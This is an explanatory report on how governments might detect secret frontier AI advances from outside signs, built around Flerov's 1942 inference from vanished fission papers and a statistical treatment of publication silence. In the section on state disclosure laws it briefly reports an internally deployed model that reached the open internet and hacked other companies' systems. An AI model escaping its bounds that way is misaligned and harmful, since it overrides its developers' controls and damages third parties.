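# Outside indicators of secret technological breakthroughs, from fission research to frontier AI

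## What a hidden AI advance is, and who is trying to see it

In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals. He took their absence as evidence of a secret bomb project.

Governments now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies build the most capable systems, and each largely decides what to reveal and when. If one of them made a large advance and kept quiet about it, a government might have to detect it from the outside. In this report, a frontier developer is a company or state body building AI systems at or near the highest capability of the time. A hidden capability gain is a large improvement in what a developer's AI can do that nobody has told the government in question about. The developer may have stayed silent for commercial reasons or because no official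 asked, rather than to deceive. An outside indicator is something a government can observe without the developer's cooperation and that is more likely if a hidden advance exists than if it does not.

### Why capability comes before release

Most frontier systems are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can operate other software. Their behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the error, called the loss. This stage uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. The chips and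 running time used for this work are called compute. Staff then test the model for skill and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and add safeguards. The last step is release to customers, which may never happen.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the developer's own organisation before or without public release. It can begin as soon as training ends, long before any customer sees the model. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government and academia. Toner and colleagues found that the companies already used their own best models to build better ones, and that researchers often started using a new model before its public release. One participant, an employee of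 a frontier company, said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

The delay between training a model and releasing it can be long. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model in March 2023. Safety testing and turning the model into a product take up some of that time. Toner and colleagues add that the delay could grow in future, because a developer may prefer to keep a model from competitors if its main value lies in speeding up the developer's own research. Some gap between the private and public frontier is therefore normal and is little evidence of a hidden advance, so analysts look for a gap much larger than usual.

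### Three kinds of hidden gain

A developer can pull ahead by using more compute, using the same compute better, or handing part of the research to AI, and these methods leave very different traces.

A larger training run leaves the most outside evidence. Someone has to buy the chips, put up a building, connect it to the grid and cool it, and every step involves suppliers, permits and lenders. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judged that states can probably see one another's AI projects well as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. A developer that already owns a large stock of chips can also move some of them from serving customers to training, without a new building. Any outside trace would then be slower or rationed service.

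A better algorithm can produce the same gain with no new hardware. Researchers express such improvements as effective compute, which compares methods by how much computation each needs to reach a fixed loss. Suppose a new method needs a quarter of what the old one did. Then

effective compute = 4 × physical compute,

and a data centre with 100,000 chips trains models as if it held 400,000. Its electricity bill need not change, and a satellite photograph of it looks the same as before. What remains is social. A few people know something valuable, and they may stop publishing on it, move behind new access rules or attract unusual offers from rivals. Even knowing that a technique exists may not help much. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that reinforcement learning on checkable problems had been a key driver of recent progress, and that outsiders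 still understood poorly how much capability it buys as companies scale it up.

The remaining route is AI that speeds up AI research. Toner and colleagues treat it as a possible source of major strategic surprise, because research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the world. They list several signs: spending that moves from staff to AI agents and compute, a growing share of compute going to experiments designed by AI, layoffs of junior research engineers alongside hiring of research scientists, and a widening gap between the models a company uses and the models it sells. Evidence of most of these is in company records. Hiring is the easiest for an outsider to see, but it may lag badly, since a company could sideline its human researchers long before it changed its hiring.

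There is a further difficulty with this route, which is that heavy internal use of AI does not by itself amount to a gain. The workshop participants disagreed about what automation would do, and one of the models they discussed borrows Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI takes over a share *p* of the research work and does it *s* times faster, while people do the rest at the old speed, then

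overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the project as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed five times, because humans still do a fifth of the work at the same speed. Other participants expected each such bottleneck to be overcome in turn, with progress compounding. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the matter in advance, since each side could explain away evidence for the other. Published measurements have not settled it. The Institute for Progress noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, whereas independent tracking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

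In practice the routes would probably overlap. Automated researchers would look for better algorithms, and a developer that found one would want to try it in a larger training run. Social traces might then appear first, and physical ones months later.

### Two observers

Whether an advance is hidden depends on who is looking. A home government, meaning one with jurisdiction over the developer, can consult tax filings, company accounts, grid connection requests, building permits and customs records. It can also compel answers, so if it doesn't know about an advance, that is partly its own choice. Toner and colleagues mention that the US government could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies share information privately.

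A foreign government has no such powers and must rely on its intelligence services and on open sources such as research papers, job advertisements and corporate announcements. The Institute for Progress suggests that American agencies could monitor Chinese developers by intercepting communications, recruiting human sources, using satellite images and infrared sensors, and tracking where AI chips go. Its suggested targets include laboratory executives, research leads, regulators, semiconductor companies and the firms that run the laboratories' computer systems. Satellites and similar remote sensors are part of a state's national technical means, the tools it uses to monitor another country without that country's help. A satellite may find a new data centre, but to learn about a better algorithm, a foreign service needs someone who has seen it or a way into the files.

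Most governments, including allied ones, are foreign observers of most frontier developers. The European Union falls somewhere between a home government and a foreign observer. It regulates models that companies offer on its market, but Toner and colleagues point out that its AI Act may not cover internal deployment outside its territory. So a model could be familiar to officials in Washington but unknown to those in Brussels and Beijing.

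### What governments are told now

In the United States, federal testing is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to create a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and to design a scheme under which developers may give the government early access to qualifying models. That access lasts up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. State laws require more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours from January 2027, as The Paypers'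 *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out. New York will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations to provide quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks arising from internal use, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These summaries are the requirement most relevant to hidden advances, but they need not reveal how capable a model is or how fast research is moving. The Institute for Progress found that neither state law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. In its reading, neither would have obliged OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internally deployed model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

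Much of this depends on what developers report, with checks to follow. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), explains that SB 53 lets companies design and disclose their own risk practices and gives public bodies the power to verify them. The report lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California has yet to address. The federal government has little capacity to verify. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that the American testing centre receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Bills before Congress would help. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research, according to the Institute for Progress. Tam's *United States*,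 a survey of the rules for developers, shows that none of the mandatory federal proposals had become law by late November. Foreign governments have even less information, since they learn only what companies publish or choose to tell them.

### How much a sign is worth

With so much left untold, an analyst has to fall back on signs, and it is easy to collect signs that mean nothing. The likelihood ratio is the test. It is the probability of seeing a signal if there is a hidden gain, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none:

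likelihood ratio = P(signal | hidden gain) ÷ P(signal | no hidden gain).

The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a short form if the analyst works in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds describe the analyst's belief before seeing the signal, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The prior odds should start from the base rate, which is how often hidden gains occur among comparable cases.

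In an invented example, an analyst considers 100 cases, each covering one developer over one year, and 10 of them involve a hidden gain. The prior odds of a hidden gain are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The signal is a developer's refusal to explain how it trained its newest model. Developers refuse in 9 of the 10 cases with a hidden gain and in 81 of the 90 without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the posterior odds are still 1 to 9. Counting gives the same answer, since 9 of the 90 refusals come from cases with a hidden gain, which is the 10% the analyst started with. Refusal accompanies nearly every hidden gain but carries no information, because it is just as common where there is none.

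A rarer signal can be stronger evidence. One example is selective silence, a fall in publication on one subject while the same people or journals go on publishing on others. Suppose it appears in 6 of the 10 cases with a hidden gain and in 9 of the 90 without. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, so seeing selective silence raises the odds of a hidden gain from 1:9 to 6:9, and the probability from 10% to 40%. Its absence lowers the probability to a little under 5%, because only 4 of the 85 cases without selective silence have a hidden gain.

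The bottom half of the ratio is usually harder to estimate. It requires a baseline, the normal level of an activity such as papers per month, taken from developers that had nothing unusual to hide. AI companies commonly keep their methods from competitors even when they have no breakthrough to hide, which pushes many likelihood ratios towards 1. An analyst can multiply the ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent, and one new confidentiality policy could easily produce three of them at once.

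## Flerov's inference from missing fission papers, 1940 to 1942

The best-known example of selective silence comes from nuclear physics, which Georgy Flerov followed closely enough to notice when papers on fission stopped appearing. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in 1938. In fission, a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, splits a uranium nucleus in two. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. This reaction can run steadily in a reactor or all at once in a bomb. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that splits most readily, but it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Anyone who wanted a bomb would have to raise that share, a process called enrichment, and in 1939 nobody knew how to do that on a large scale.

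Soviet physicists learned of the discovery of fission from foreign journals in February 1939, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the Leningrad institute where Flerov worked. Such news normally travelled this way, though Western physicists also came to Soviet conferences. *Атомная эра*, a history from the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, lists Rudolf Peierls among the foreigners at a Moscow meeting in 1937.

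Peierls then published a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, the historian David Holloway described how physicists in Britain and the Soviet Union used the paper. In Britain, Peierls and Otto Frisch built on it in a secret 1940 memorandum, which showed that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. In the Soviet Union, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used it to arrive at about 10 kilograms. A British committee later settled on 25 pounds (roughly 11 kilograms). Peierls recalled in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish the paper at all, and its use in both countries is a strong argument for withholding later work of this kind.

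### When the papers stopped

Accounts differ on when open publications on uranium disappeared. Dyakov and Gurevich say it was from the middle of 1940. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date it to the end of that year and add that Germany, Britain and the United States had by then classified their nuclear work. In the popular version, which the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) repeats, Flerov found that nobody in England, America or Germany had published on fission for two years. If either Russian date is right, that is a little too long, since the gap was between about 16 and 22 months when he wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

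Flerov's own paper was among the last on fission to appear before open publication stopped. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak were measuring fission in uranium with an ionisation chamber, which detects charged fragments. When they removed the neutron source, the chamber still registered fission. They repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station, where the ground overhead would block cosmic rays, and the effect remained. Uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by anything, which physicists call spontaneous fission. This matters to bomb designers because the neutrons it releases can start a chain reaction too early.

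Their report appeared in the American journal *Physical Review*, and no one responded. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, thinks the American authorities thought it prudent to hide their interest. He may be right, but most short papers get no published reply, even in peacetime, so one unanswered paper must be very weak evidence of secrecy, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The silence may have seemed more significant to Flerov, because he knew how surprising the result was.

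### The letters

Soviet nuclear research all but stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Flerov enlisted and went to an air force academy to train as a bomber engineer. In December he got permission to travel to Kazan, where his institute had moved, and gave a seminar urging his colleagues to restart the work, but they made no decision at the meeting. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* records that the physicist Isai Gurevich, who was in the audience, thought the case serious and well-grounded.

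Flerov seems to have noticed the missing papers after this. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary notice, dates the discovery to 1942 and attributes it to luck, since he happened to get hold of recent foreign journals in which the nuclear articles had stopped appearing. The Linda Hall Library says he searched the journals on purpose. Either way, he was already campaigning for nuclear research before he had this argument for it. The argument could still be right, but anyone reading his letters had reason to check it carefully.

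Flerov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, with pages of calculations for a chain reaction using fast neutrons and a sketch of a gun-type bomb, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium into another. Kurchatov did not reply. Flerov also wrote to Stalin and to Sergei Kaftanov, who handled science for the State Defence Committee, the small group that ran the Soviet war effort. He asked Stalin for a meeting on nuclear research. He warned that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home.

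The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Dyakov and Gurevich write that the fate of the originals of Flerov's letters to the government is still unknown, but that one of them did reach Kaftanov. Kaftanov was a good recipient because he had visited Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the brief period of Soviet-German friendship before the invasion and did not need fission explained to him.

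### Testing the argument

Flerov's reasoning can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. Until 1940, physicists in Britain, the United States and Germany published freely on fission.
2. By early 1942, papers on fission had disappeared from their journals.
3. The subject was too promising for all of them to have dropped it.
4. Physicists who keep working and stop publishing are keeping secrets, and in wartime the likely reason is a weapon.

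He concluded that the Western Allies and Germany were working on a uranium bomb.

The second premise has ordinary alternatives: unreliable wartime post, paper shortages at journals, and physicists leaving their laboratories to work on radar. Failed deliveries can't explain the gap if Flerov had recent issues. Paper shortages would have reduced articles on every subject, but he noticed only that fission papers were missing. Radar is harder to rule out. It needed people who were good with electronics, as experimental nuclear physicists were, so their papers might have declined faster than those of other physicists even without a bomb project.

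Checking the authors by name helps less than one might expect, because physicists who left for radar laboratories and those who left for bomb laboratories both stopped publishing altogether. A physicist who had stopped publishing on fission but still published on other subjects would be revealing. The silence does look selective by journal, but it is much harder to establish whether it was selective by person.

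The Soviet record is a more serious problem for the argument. Zeldovich and Khariton sent the second part of a review of fission, including a correct estimate of critical mass, to a Soviet journal in 1941, but it did not appear until 1983. Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines, and his team had demagnetised more than 50 ships by late October 1941. An American who read Soviet journals the way Flerov read American ones could have found a similar gap and concluded that the Soviet Union was building a bomb, when it had stopped work.

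Germany also complicates Flerov's inference, because it had a secret uranium project but, according to Holloway, essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb. He cites an estimate of about 1,000 people in the whole effort. The same outward silence therefore accompanied a real bomb programme in Britain and America, a modest research project in Germany and almost nothing in the Soviet Union.

The timing does not quite fit either. The papers had stopped appearing by the end of 1940 at the latest, when British physicists were already studying whether a bomb was possible but neither the British nor the American government had decided to build one. The British government made that decision in the late summer of 1941, and President Roosevelt approved further American work that October. Some of the early silence was probably precaution, of the kind Peierls had considered when he hesitated over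 his paper. Flerov was right in April 1942 because the projects were under way by then, but the same letter would have been wrong in January 1941.

Even if fission research had become a military secret, its aim might not have been a bomb. Uranium was also a possible fuel for ships and submarines, and in February 1943 the Soviet government was still asking its physicists to report on "a uranium bomb or uranium fuel".

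Flerov knew which articles ought to have been in the journals because he had been writing one of them. A lieutenant with no physics would have read the same issues without noticing that anything was missing. Flerov's calculations had also persuaded him that a bomb could work, which gave him a higher prior than most. The missing papers would have meant much less to a physicist who thought a bomb was decades away.

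Some numbers show how much depends on the precautionary explanation. All of them are assumptions, chosen for illustration. Say that before looking at the journals an analyst puts the chance of a serious foreign bomb effort at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If there is such an effort, the chance of seeing fission papers vanish while other physics continues is 80%. If there is none, radar work and general disruption would produce the same pattern 10% of the time. Then

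likelihood ratio = 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8,

and by Bayes' rule the odds become 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. Now allow for physicists who withhold papers merely because the subject might turn out to be dangerous, and suppose this raises the second figure from 10% to 40%. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2,

the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability is 33%. The analyst has seen exactly the same journals in both cases. The answer depends on how often cautious scientists go quiet with no project behind them, and Flerov had hardly any earlier cases from which to estimate that.

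### What the Soviet government already knew

While Flerov was working from journals, the Soviet secret police had a British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb. In July 1941 the British government's MAUD Committee, six physicists examining the Frisch-Peierls argument, reported that a bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. John Cairncross, one of the British spies known as the Cambridge Five, passed the report to the Soviet embassy in London. It reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov's letter to Stalin.

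Holloway gives two reasons why nothing happened. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon three years away was less urgent. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap because the material from the Cambridge spies was so good.

Flerov's observation could have supported the British report. The British could have planted a false report with one convincing document and one false spy, but faking the absence of fission papers as well would have required the cooperation of physicists and editors in two countries for more than a year. The spy's report and the missing papers were about as independent as two signs of the same project can be, so each should have made the other more credible. But Flerov's letter had gone to Kaftanov, and the British report was with Beria. Kurchatov, who could judge both, first saw the intelligence in October or November 1942. He found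 that it was the work of very good physicists and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

The delay at the top was even longer. Builo (2018), in *Тайна «атомной тетради»*, an article in a Russian military history journal, says that Beria's staff prepared a memorandum for Stalin in March 1942 but that Beria didn't send it until 6 October. Stalin had already signed a decree on 28 September ordering the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Beria was not among the five people who received the decree's full text.

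### How much the letter mattered

Builo suggests that a captured notebook, rather than the British report, may have prompted the decree. On the night of 23 February 1942, Soviet troops raided a German garrison on the Sea of Azov and brought back a notebook of formulas and diagrams. Colonel Ilya Starinov, a sabotage specialist, sent it to Kaftanov's office, where a chemist concluded that it dealt seriously with the military use of atomic energy. Kaftanov recalled in a 1985 memoir that the notebook and Flerov's warning together led him and Abram Ioffe, the head of Flerov's institute, to write to the State Defence Committee. Some departments objected, including the state planning agency. Stalin paced his office for a while, then said that it had to be done.

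The story of the notebook has weak points. Kaftanov's recollections did not appear in print until more than forty years after the events, and he attributes the notebook to Ukrainian partisans, which Builo says is wrong. The secret police report on the raid doesn't mention the notebook, and Starinov's account comes from a letter to Builo's own father. The notebook's exact contents remain unknown. Still, Holloway also says that information about German work reached Stalin by a separate route, and that Ioffe then drafted the directive. If both accounts are right, evidence about German work helped to persuade Stalin, even though Germany was not going to build a bomb.

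The dates offer some support for Flerov. Dyakov and Gurevich report that the government took its first decisions on the subject in May 1942. On 5 June a commission recalled Flerov from the army along with other physicists, at first only until the end of the year. Ioffe pressed for a full discharge, and Flerov was back at the institute on 20 August, more than a month before the decree. He may have been recalled because of his letters, or because Ioffe had been asking for his nuclear physicists anyway.

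An earlier proposal gives a rough idea of what the argument from silence added. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, wrote to the defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, that a cubic metre of uranium oxide could yield as much energy as the Dnieper dam produced in 25 years (Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). He wrote that uranium could also give aircraft almost unlimited range and would very probably make an explosive of unheard-of power. He and his colleagues Fritz Lange and Vladimir Shpinel had designed a centrifuge with several chambers for enrichment, the hardest step, and a commission of the Academy of Sciences had approved the method. He asked for a special laboratory.

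This was his last attempt. He and Shpinel had already sent the army's inventions office a design for a bomb. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute that archives such documents, they wanted the work kept secret. Leading scientists in Moscow were strongly critical, and no military programme followed.

Maslov drew his case from recent research papers, most of them foreign. He wrote about two to eight months after those papers had stopped, and nothing in his letter suggests that he had noticed. Even a specialist with good reason to care could apparently overlook the missing papers in the early months, when a warning would have been most useful. Maslov could tell the government about an opportunity, but it was Flerov, a year later, who could warn that other countries might already be acting on it.

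Too much else had changed to credit the silence with the difference. The Soviet Union was at peace when Maslov wrote but fighting for its survival when Flerov did, and by then Kaftanov also had a German notebook. The Kharkov work was also used. The decree of September 1942 required the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences to plan for uranium enrichment and put Lange in charge, according to the archive's summary to the Wilson Center's *Распоряжение ГКО № 2352сс «Об организации работ по урану»* (1942).

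Historians and institutions divide the credit differently. In the Linda Hall Library's simple version, Flerov asked Stalin for a bomb programme and Stalin "promptly" set one up. This took five months, and there is no proof that Stalin had read Flerov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, say that secret reports of British and American work turned the Kremlin's attention to its nuclear scientists. That may well be true of the project as it grew, but it is hard to reconcile with Beria's memorandum arriving eight days after the decree, unless Stalin had already heard through another channel. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit scientists whose opinions intelligence supported. In a note to a 1944 letter from Kurchatov to Beria, the archive also credits both scientists and intelligence with prodding Stalin.

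The letter is famous partly for political reasons. Builo points out that the official Soviet account had the country's scientists building the bomb entirely on their own, spurred by Flerov's letter. This account suited a government that denied having stolen American designs. Many of the scientists believed it themselves and learned of the espionage only when the archives opened. The letter probably helped persuade Kaftanov, which mattered because he then argued for the project in front of Stalin, but the evidence doesn't support claims that it did more.

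The project Stalin had agreed to was very small. Kurchatov, whom the government put in charge, started with 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium and two lathes. His laboratory had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff. Stalin turned the work into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people.

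## Reading publication silence among AI developers

An analyst who wanted to apply Flerov's method to an AI company would start with a list of researchers and a list of subjects. The list of researchers is manageable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a study of how governments might police a treaty limiting such research, estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier development. The frontier companies have only thousands of technical staff, and old author lists would supply many of their names.

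A useful subject to track is narrow enough that one discovery would stop publication on it and active enough that outsiders would notice, as fission was in 1940. "Reinforcement learning" is too broad, because a company could hide its best method and still publish on dozens of others. A single training trick is too narrow, because the company may have published only two papers on it, and nobody would notice the absence of a third.

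Papers are worth monitoring because a better algorithm may leave no physical trace, at least at first. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and eight chips are too few for a satellite to detect. Scher adds, however, that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a developer would need far more compute to confirm a discovery.

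### Building a baseline

The record includes journal and conference papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), conference submissions, code, and system cards, in which developers describe a model and how they tested it. Some of these sources are more useful than others.

Papers and preprints are the best of these indicators, but they are slow. If a team makes a discovery in January and its managers stop further papers that day, earlier work on the same subject may continue to appear until the summer. The analyst then needs several more months to be sure that publication has stopped.

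Unpublished code is nearly useless as a sign of a secret breakthrough, because a company that has never published its training code is not changing its behavior by withholding it this year. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that companies release most models without their training code. In 2025 the most common form of release was an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

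System cards are published irregularly for reasons unrelated to secret advances. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's card for its Deep Research model was also weeks late. Google said it had tested Gemini before release, so it presumably had unpublished results. But anyone could already use both models, so the delays can't have kept them secret. An analyst who treated a late card as a warning would have raised two false alarms within a few months.

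Whatever the source, raw counts can mislead. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), a study of China's research output and international collaboration, relies on shares and comparisons within fields, because a change in the number of papers may only reflect growth in the whole system. The same approach suits AI companies. Suppose a company publishes 40 papers a month and 10% of them concern one subject. If each paper has a 10% chance of being on that subject, then in a month with none

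P(no papers on the subject) = 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%.

If the company has meanwhile cut its total output to 20 papers, the figure is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a month without papers on the subject is much less surprising.

*The Securitization of Science* also sorts fields into high, medium and low tiers by their potential military use. An analyst of AI could rank subjects by how valuable a hidden method would be, and should do so before looking at publication counts, to avoid deciding that a subject matters just because developers are publishing less about it.

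### How long a silence has to be

For a single subject, the simplest model assumes that papers arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. This is the Poisson model. If *r* is the average number of papers a month and *t* is the number of months, then

P(no papers in *t* months) = e^(−*rt*).

One month without papers in a busy subject can be less likely than six months without papers in a quiet one. A subject that averages 4 papers a month has about a 2% chance (e⁻⁴) of producing none in a given month, while a subject that averages 0.5 papers a month has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of producing none in a given six months.

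A subject that averages 0.5 papers a month has about a 5% chance of producing none in a given six months. An intelligence agency would watch many subjects, and if it watched 300 like this, about 15 would be silent in any given six months by chance alone. Longer monitoring produces more false alarms because a gap can begin at any time. Over two years, each subject has about a 44% chance of at least one six-month gap, so around 130 of the 300 would trigger a false alarm at some point.

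The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 300 subjects at about 5% in a given period, the analyst divides 5% by 300 and reacts only to silences less likely than that to occur by chance. The table lists the length of silence needed under each rule.

| Average papers a month | Watching one subject | Watching 300 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 months | 17.4 months |
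| 1 | 3.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 0.7 months | 2.2 months |

For the quietest subjects, the analyst has to wait almost a year and a half, about as long as the gap Flerov noticed. A hidden AI advance could have serious effects well before then, so the method is practical only for subjects on which a company publishes often.

The Poisson model also makes silences look rarer than they are, because researchers finish papers in bursts before conference deadlines and a team may release several together. If a company averaged 0.5 papers a month but always released them in pairs, there would be 0.25 releases a month, and the probability of six silent months would rise from 5% to e⁻¹·⁵, or 22%. A careful analyst would check the formula against the gaps in the company's past publications.

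### How AI companies became less open

A company's past publications are a useful baseline only if it still publishes under the same rules, and most leading developers have changed theirs. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training data and the compute used. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all of these and the training method, citing competition and safety. Those reasons apply to almost any commercial model, whether or not it contains a breakthrough. OpenAI also published the report when it released the model, so the omissions gave outsiders no advance warning.

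Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had tightened its rules on publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which carries part of the story, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and an approval process in which researchers often had to persuade several members of staff. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models rely. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. This is good evidence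 of a stricter policy, though all of it comes from one newspaper's interviews.

Soon after an embargo like this began, papers on every strategic subject would stop for up to six months, then resume at roughly the old rate, half a year late. For a subject with 0.5 papers a month, the formula gives a six-month gap a 5% probability. Such gaps would appear in dozens of subjects at once, which would point to a new policy rather than dozens of discoveries.

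The broadest measure of openness also fell in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use the models after release. The 2025 edition was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

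The headline figure exaggerates the change. *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cautions that the 2025 edition used new criteria. That edition also added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. The 2023 average was 37, and 2024 may have been the unusual year because the researchers had asked companies to submit reports, in which the companies disclosed information they had never published.

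Scores for individual companies are more useful here. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. Neither Mistral nor Meta had the strongest models in 2025, which suggests that growing secrecy is not a reliable sign of a hidden lead. Some disclosures evidently lapse for ordinary reasons. AI21 Labs, a much smaller developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but stopped in 2025, although it was still among the index's top scorers.

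In China the change came later and mainly affected the models themselves. Many Chinese developers had released open weights, which anyone could download and run. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces Alibaba's retreat from this practice to September 2025, when the company launched Qwen3-Max without downloadable weights. Alibaba released three more closed models within three days around the start of April 2026. Z.ai, another leading developer, also kept its GLM-5-Turbo model closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to Chinese developers' need for paying customers, since they have much less investment than American ones. Alibaba's target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years fits that explanation.

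AI developers did not generally retreat from open models. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, argued in April that Alibaba should not yet be taken as typical, because free models bring Chinese companies users and influence. In a September ranking reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. However, a company can release a model's weights without disclosing how it made the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. A company can also publish its methods while keeping the model itself closed.

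### What commercial secrecy does to the signal

Routine secrecy pushes the likelihood ratio of a silence towards 1. Even without routine secrecy, if exactly one of the 300 subjects at 0.5 papers a month concealed a gain and was certain to go silent, about 15 of the other 299 would also be silent over six months by chance. Only one of the 16 silent subjects, or about 6%, would then be concealing a gain.

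Now suppose the company also withholds papers on 60 of the other subjects to protect its products. About 12 of the remaining 239 are silent by chance. The analyst sees 73 silent subjects, of which one, a little over 1%, conceals a gain. The likelihood ratio has dropped from about 20 to about 4. These numbers are invented, but the ratio would fall with other numbers too.

Developers sometimes withhold research because the results are unfavorable. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, another account of the *Financial Times* story, reports that the laboratory held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. An outsider who noticed that papers comparing the two companies' models had stopped appearing might suspect that Google had pulled ahead, even though the unpublished results may have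 shown that it was behind.

Reorganisation is another ordinary cause. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reported in July 2026, again citing the *Financial Times*, that within a year Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors. AlphaFold is Google's protein-structure prediction system, and these researchers will probably now publish less on proteins. A declining paper count would not show whether Google had lost interest in the subject or had found more valuable work for them.

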